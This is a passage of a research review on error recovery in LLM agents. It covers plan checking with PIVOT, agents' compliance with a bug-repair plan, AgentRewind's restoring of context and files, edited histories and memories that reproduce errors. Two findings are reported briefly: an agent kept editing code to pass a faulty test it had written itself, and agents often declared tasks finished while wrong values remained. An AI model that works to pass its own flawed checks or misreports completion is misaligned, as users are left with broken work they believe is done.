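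| Task | ReAct | PIVOT, judging itself | PIVOT, told what it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86.0% | 89.3% | 96.2% |
| Shopping | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |
| General questions (GAIA) | 57.0% | 64.8% | 71.5% |

PIVOT's headline improvement of up to about 94% comes from the version with outside feedback. Without that feedback, the relative improvement on shopping was about 10%. In practice, an agent seldom has a program that can list every unmet requirement, so the middle column is a better guide to how much PIVOT can help.

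Finding the faulty step seems to matter less than the final check. Removing the final check lowered the average travel-planning score across five models by 13.3 points, while removing the regular comparison with the plan lowered it by 4.2. Without the final check, the remaining three prompts averaged 50.5%, slightly below plain ReAct's 53.1%.

The agents' failures help explain this. In 27 of 112 failed runs, a rule-based check found that the itinerary conflicted with the request or the tool results. In all 27, the agent had already found the right value and first wrote the wrong one while assembling the itinerary. In one example, a user asked for the cheapest direct Airbus flight from Harbin to Beijing, and the agent chose a Boeing. The final check sorted through the flights by aircraft type and found the right one. The agent then rebuilt its plan, and its score rose from 0.125 to 0.875.

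Errors can also become hard to recover from well before they appear in the answer. Zhang and colleagues had a model continue 20 failed runs from successive points. In 14 of them, the last point from which the model could recover was partway through. This point is hard to locate, since a single attempt came within one step of the majority result only 63% of the time. An agent choosing where to start repairs will therefore often keep a mistake or discard sound work.

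#### Agents that do not follow the plan

Checking against a plan helps only if the agent follows it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software. The standard instructions gave a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, edit the code and validate the repair.

The compliance score is the geometric mean of the share of planned phases the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and a score that falls when it adds phases outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, edits it and stops has completed two of the four planned phases, so it scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for staying within the plan. Its compliance score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63.

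The agents sometimes committed too little to the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase, especially on easier bugs, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 skipped phases or reordered them. Some of this was sensible, since an agent may not need to reproduce a bug that the user has described precisely. But all four models solved fewer problems when the researchers removed the plan, and for two of them, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones.

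Repeating the plan every five steps raised success in all four models. It clearly improved compliance with the plan only in DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders may also have helped in other ways, such as by refocusing the agent on the task.

A plan can also make an agent rigid. Without the plan, each model solved between 11 and 34 bugs that it had not solved with the plan, although only 4 to 16 of these differences persisted when the researchers repeated the runs. With the plan, the agent had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept editing the code to pass it, whereas without the plan it skipped the test and repaired the bug.

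A plan with a phase missing could do more harm than having no plan, but for DeepSeek-R1, part of the harm came from formatting errors. In 349 runs without the reproduction phase, it kept writing tool calls in the wrong format until the run ended.

### Returning to an earlier state

Restarting a chain of thought only requires removing text, but an agent may also have changed files. AgentRewind saves the context and the files in the agent's workspace each time the agent calls the model. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it can list the saved states, choose one and write a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores the context and files from that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

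*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Have a monitor block unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
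| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Restarting with notes gave GPT-5.4 more than half of the improvement. With the smaller model, the difference in success rate between restarting and rewinding could be due to chance. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, rewinding solved 83.1% of the 89 tasks, only four tasks more than continuing (78.7%), and restarting solved 70.8%.

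Zhuang and colleagues also divided the 82 tasks into thirds by the length of the runs in which the agent simply continued. Rewinding beat the best alternative by a modest margin in the shortest third and by much more in the other two. This may be because rewinding saves more work on long tasks, but agents that get stuck also produce long runs, so the longer groups probably contain more failures for rewinding to fix.

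In a more direct comparison, the researchers took 50 failed runs and made two copies of each. They told both agents that the last approach had failed and asked for a different one. The agent that could rewind completed 15 of the 50 tasks, while the agent that could only continue completed 4.

#### When the text goes back but the files do not

One of the test tasks shows why both have to be restored. An agent repairs a program library and then catalogues a set of image files. Six of the files are deliberately malformed, and the agent must leave them unchanged so that later tests can confirm the library rejects them. The agent runs the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrites the six files with valid images.

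Suppose the software restores the text from just before this step but leaves the files alone. The context still describes six malformed files, but the files on disk are now valid images. When the agent runs the program again with the right setting, the program finds nothing malformed to record, so the submission fails even though the latest command was correct. The agent needs to know both that the first setting was wrong and that the original files are gone.

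| What the software restores | What the context shows | What is on the disk | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The files were overwritten | Valid images | Recreate the originals |
| Text only | The originals are untouched | Valid images | Discover the damage first |
| Files only | The files were overwritten | The originals | Notice that the damage is gone |
| Text and files | The originals are untouched | The originals | Use the right setting |

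In the test, the agent that continued tried to recreate the files, but its copies did not match the originals, and it met nine of ten requirements. The agent that restarted recovered the originals each time but lost its library repairs, and after 26 restarts it met eight. The agent that rewound kept the repairs, recovered the originals and met all ten.

When Zhuang and colleagues restored the text but not the files, GPT-5.4's average success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when it simply continued. Restoring the files but not the text gave 65.9%, and restoring both without adding a note gave 51.2%. The model always chose its most likely next token, so without a note it would tend to repeat the same steps, as Gumaan found with clean retries.

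AgentRewind cannot unsend an email or undo a request to an outside service. It also relies on an outside test to show that the agent has failed.

### Changing what the agent remembers

A long context can mislead an agent and takes a lot of computation to process, so some systems shorten or correct the agent's history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the corrected history does not match the world.

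In the first experiment, agents used tools to find the right value for each slot in a grid, such as a weekly plan. The researchers froze 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue each run with four versions of the history, leaving the wrong value in the grid each time. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or incorrect slots that the model got right.

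| History | Slots correct |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| Neutral note added | 50.6% |
| Note added that identifies the error and gives the right value | 65.8% |
| Past action rewritten as though the agent had saved the right value | 43.7% |

Both edited histories contained the right value, but the truthful note helped and the rewritten action hurt. The rewritten history removed the sign that something needed repair, but that cannot fully explain the loss, because most of it occurred in slots that the edit did not mention.

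The comparison also favours the note because it appeared as a message from the user, and Chen and colleagues found that models respond more readily to errors from that source. Most of the note's benefit was in the slot whose answer it supplied. In a separate test, a note that identified the error without giving the right value had no clear effect.

The second experiment changed the database as well as the history. Just after an agent wrote something to the database, the researchers either kept or undid the write, and made the history report either success or failure. The table shows how often the models completed the whole task.

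| State of the database | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write undone | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Write kept | 48.8% | 38.5% |

Models did better when the report of an action's success or failure was true. A false report of success led them to skip work they still had to do, and a false report of failure could lead them to repeat work they had already done. In tasks where the original action had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. Six of the eight models tested showed the same pattern clearly. Differences in wording may account for part of the effect, since only the failure report stated that no data had changed.

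These experiments do not show how often real history-cleaning systems make such mistakes. But agents' histories can be wrong even without editing. In the runs that supplied the grid experiment's cases, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the grid held a wrong value that the history had confirmed as saved.

#### Memories that bring an error back

Some agents also keep memories from one task to the next, which may include records of past runs or rules that a model has drawn from those records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule could remain after it is deleted, which they call error reproduction.

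Suppose the delivery robot once walked up to a door with a red lamp and found it open, so it stored the rule that red lamps can be ignored. On later trips it walks up to more red lamps and stores records of those trips in its memory. If someone then deletes the rule, a model that looks for lessons in the records will find many trips on which the robot ignored red lamps, and it may write the same rule again.

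Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores the records and results of past runs but no rules. For each new task, the agent either uses relevant records directly or has a model draw guidance from them for that task only. A selection rule chooses between these options according to what has worked on similar tasks.

The researchers tested three models on three sets of tasks. The average success rate across the nine combinations was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with stored records alone, 49.0% with stored rules alone and 49.3% with both records and rules. They also compared discarding the guidance with keeping it for later tasks.

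| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that stored guidance can do harm, but weaker evidence that the harm comes from reproducing errors, since a rule that suits one task may be wrong for the next. Wang and colleagues found associations between older and newer rules, but these do not show that the older rules produced the newer ones. Anti-Persistence could also let errors return, because the old records stay in memory.

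### Needs, risks and extra attempts

The remedies depend on different resources, and each can fail when its conditions are missing.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Outside evidence, if the agent's premise is wrong | Sound plans, after false alarms |
| Describing a failed call | An error report detailed enough to describe | Details that the agent needs to find the fault |
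| Checking against a plan | A suitable plan and requirements the agent can test | Useful departures from the plan |
| Rewinding | A test that reveals failure, and changes the software can undo | Sound work done after the chosen point |
| Correcting the history | Knowledge of the true state of the world | Evidence that something still needs repair |
| Temporary guidance | Records of past runs | Little directly, but old errors can return |

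A remedy can also appear to work because it gives the agent more attempts. If an agent solves half of its tasks on the first attempt and a program reports each success, it would solve 75% with two independent attempts and 87.5% with three. The gain is usually smaller in practice because an agent tends to fail on the same tasks each time. A method that retries still needs to be compared with plain retries that use as much computation.

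The experiments on edited histories largely avoid this problem. Pakhomov and colleagues gave every version the same limit on steps and compared the truthful note with a neutral one of equal length. Gumaan's descriptions of failed calls required no extra generated tokens, although fewer repeated calls do not necessarily mean more completed tasks. Of the four memory designs, Anti-Persistence made the fewest model calls on average, so extra calls do not explain its lead.

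The evidence is mixed on whether extra computation explains PIVOT's gains. On the travel and shopping tasks they solved, agents using PIVOT needed only a fifth to a third as many additional tokens as agents using rival revision methods, so extra computation is unlikely to explain its advantage over those methods. But PIVOT still used more tokens than plain ReAct. Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on the model's ordinary reasoning from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens and found no consistent gain. However, the model used only about 230 tokens on average, so the higher limit may have added almost no computation. They also did not compare the version of PIVOT that uses outside feedback with repeated ReAct runs in which the same scoring program selected a successful run.

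AgentRewind had no limit on steps or tokens. A run ended only when the agent succeeded or failed five times in a row on the same requirement, so an agent that failed on different requirements could continue for longer. Agents that restarted also got repeated attempts, so the attempts alone are less likely to explain GPT-5.4's better results with rewinding. Rewinding's advantage over continuing is harder to interpret. A stricter test would stop every agent after the same number of tokens, counting tokens used on work the agent later discarded.
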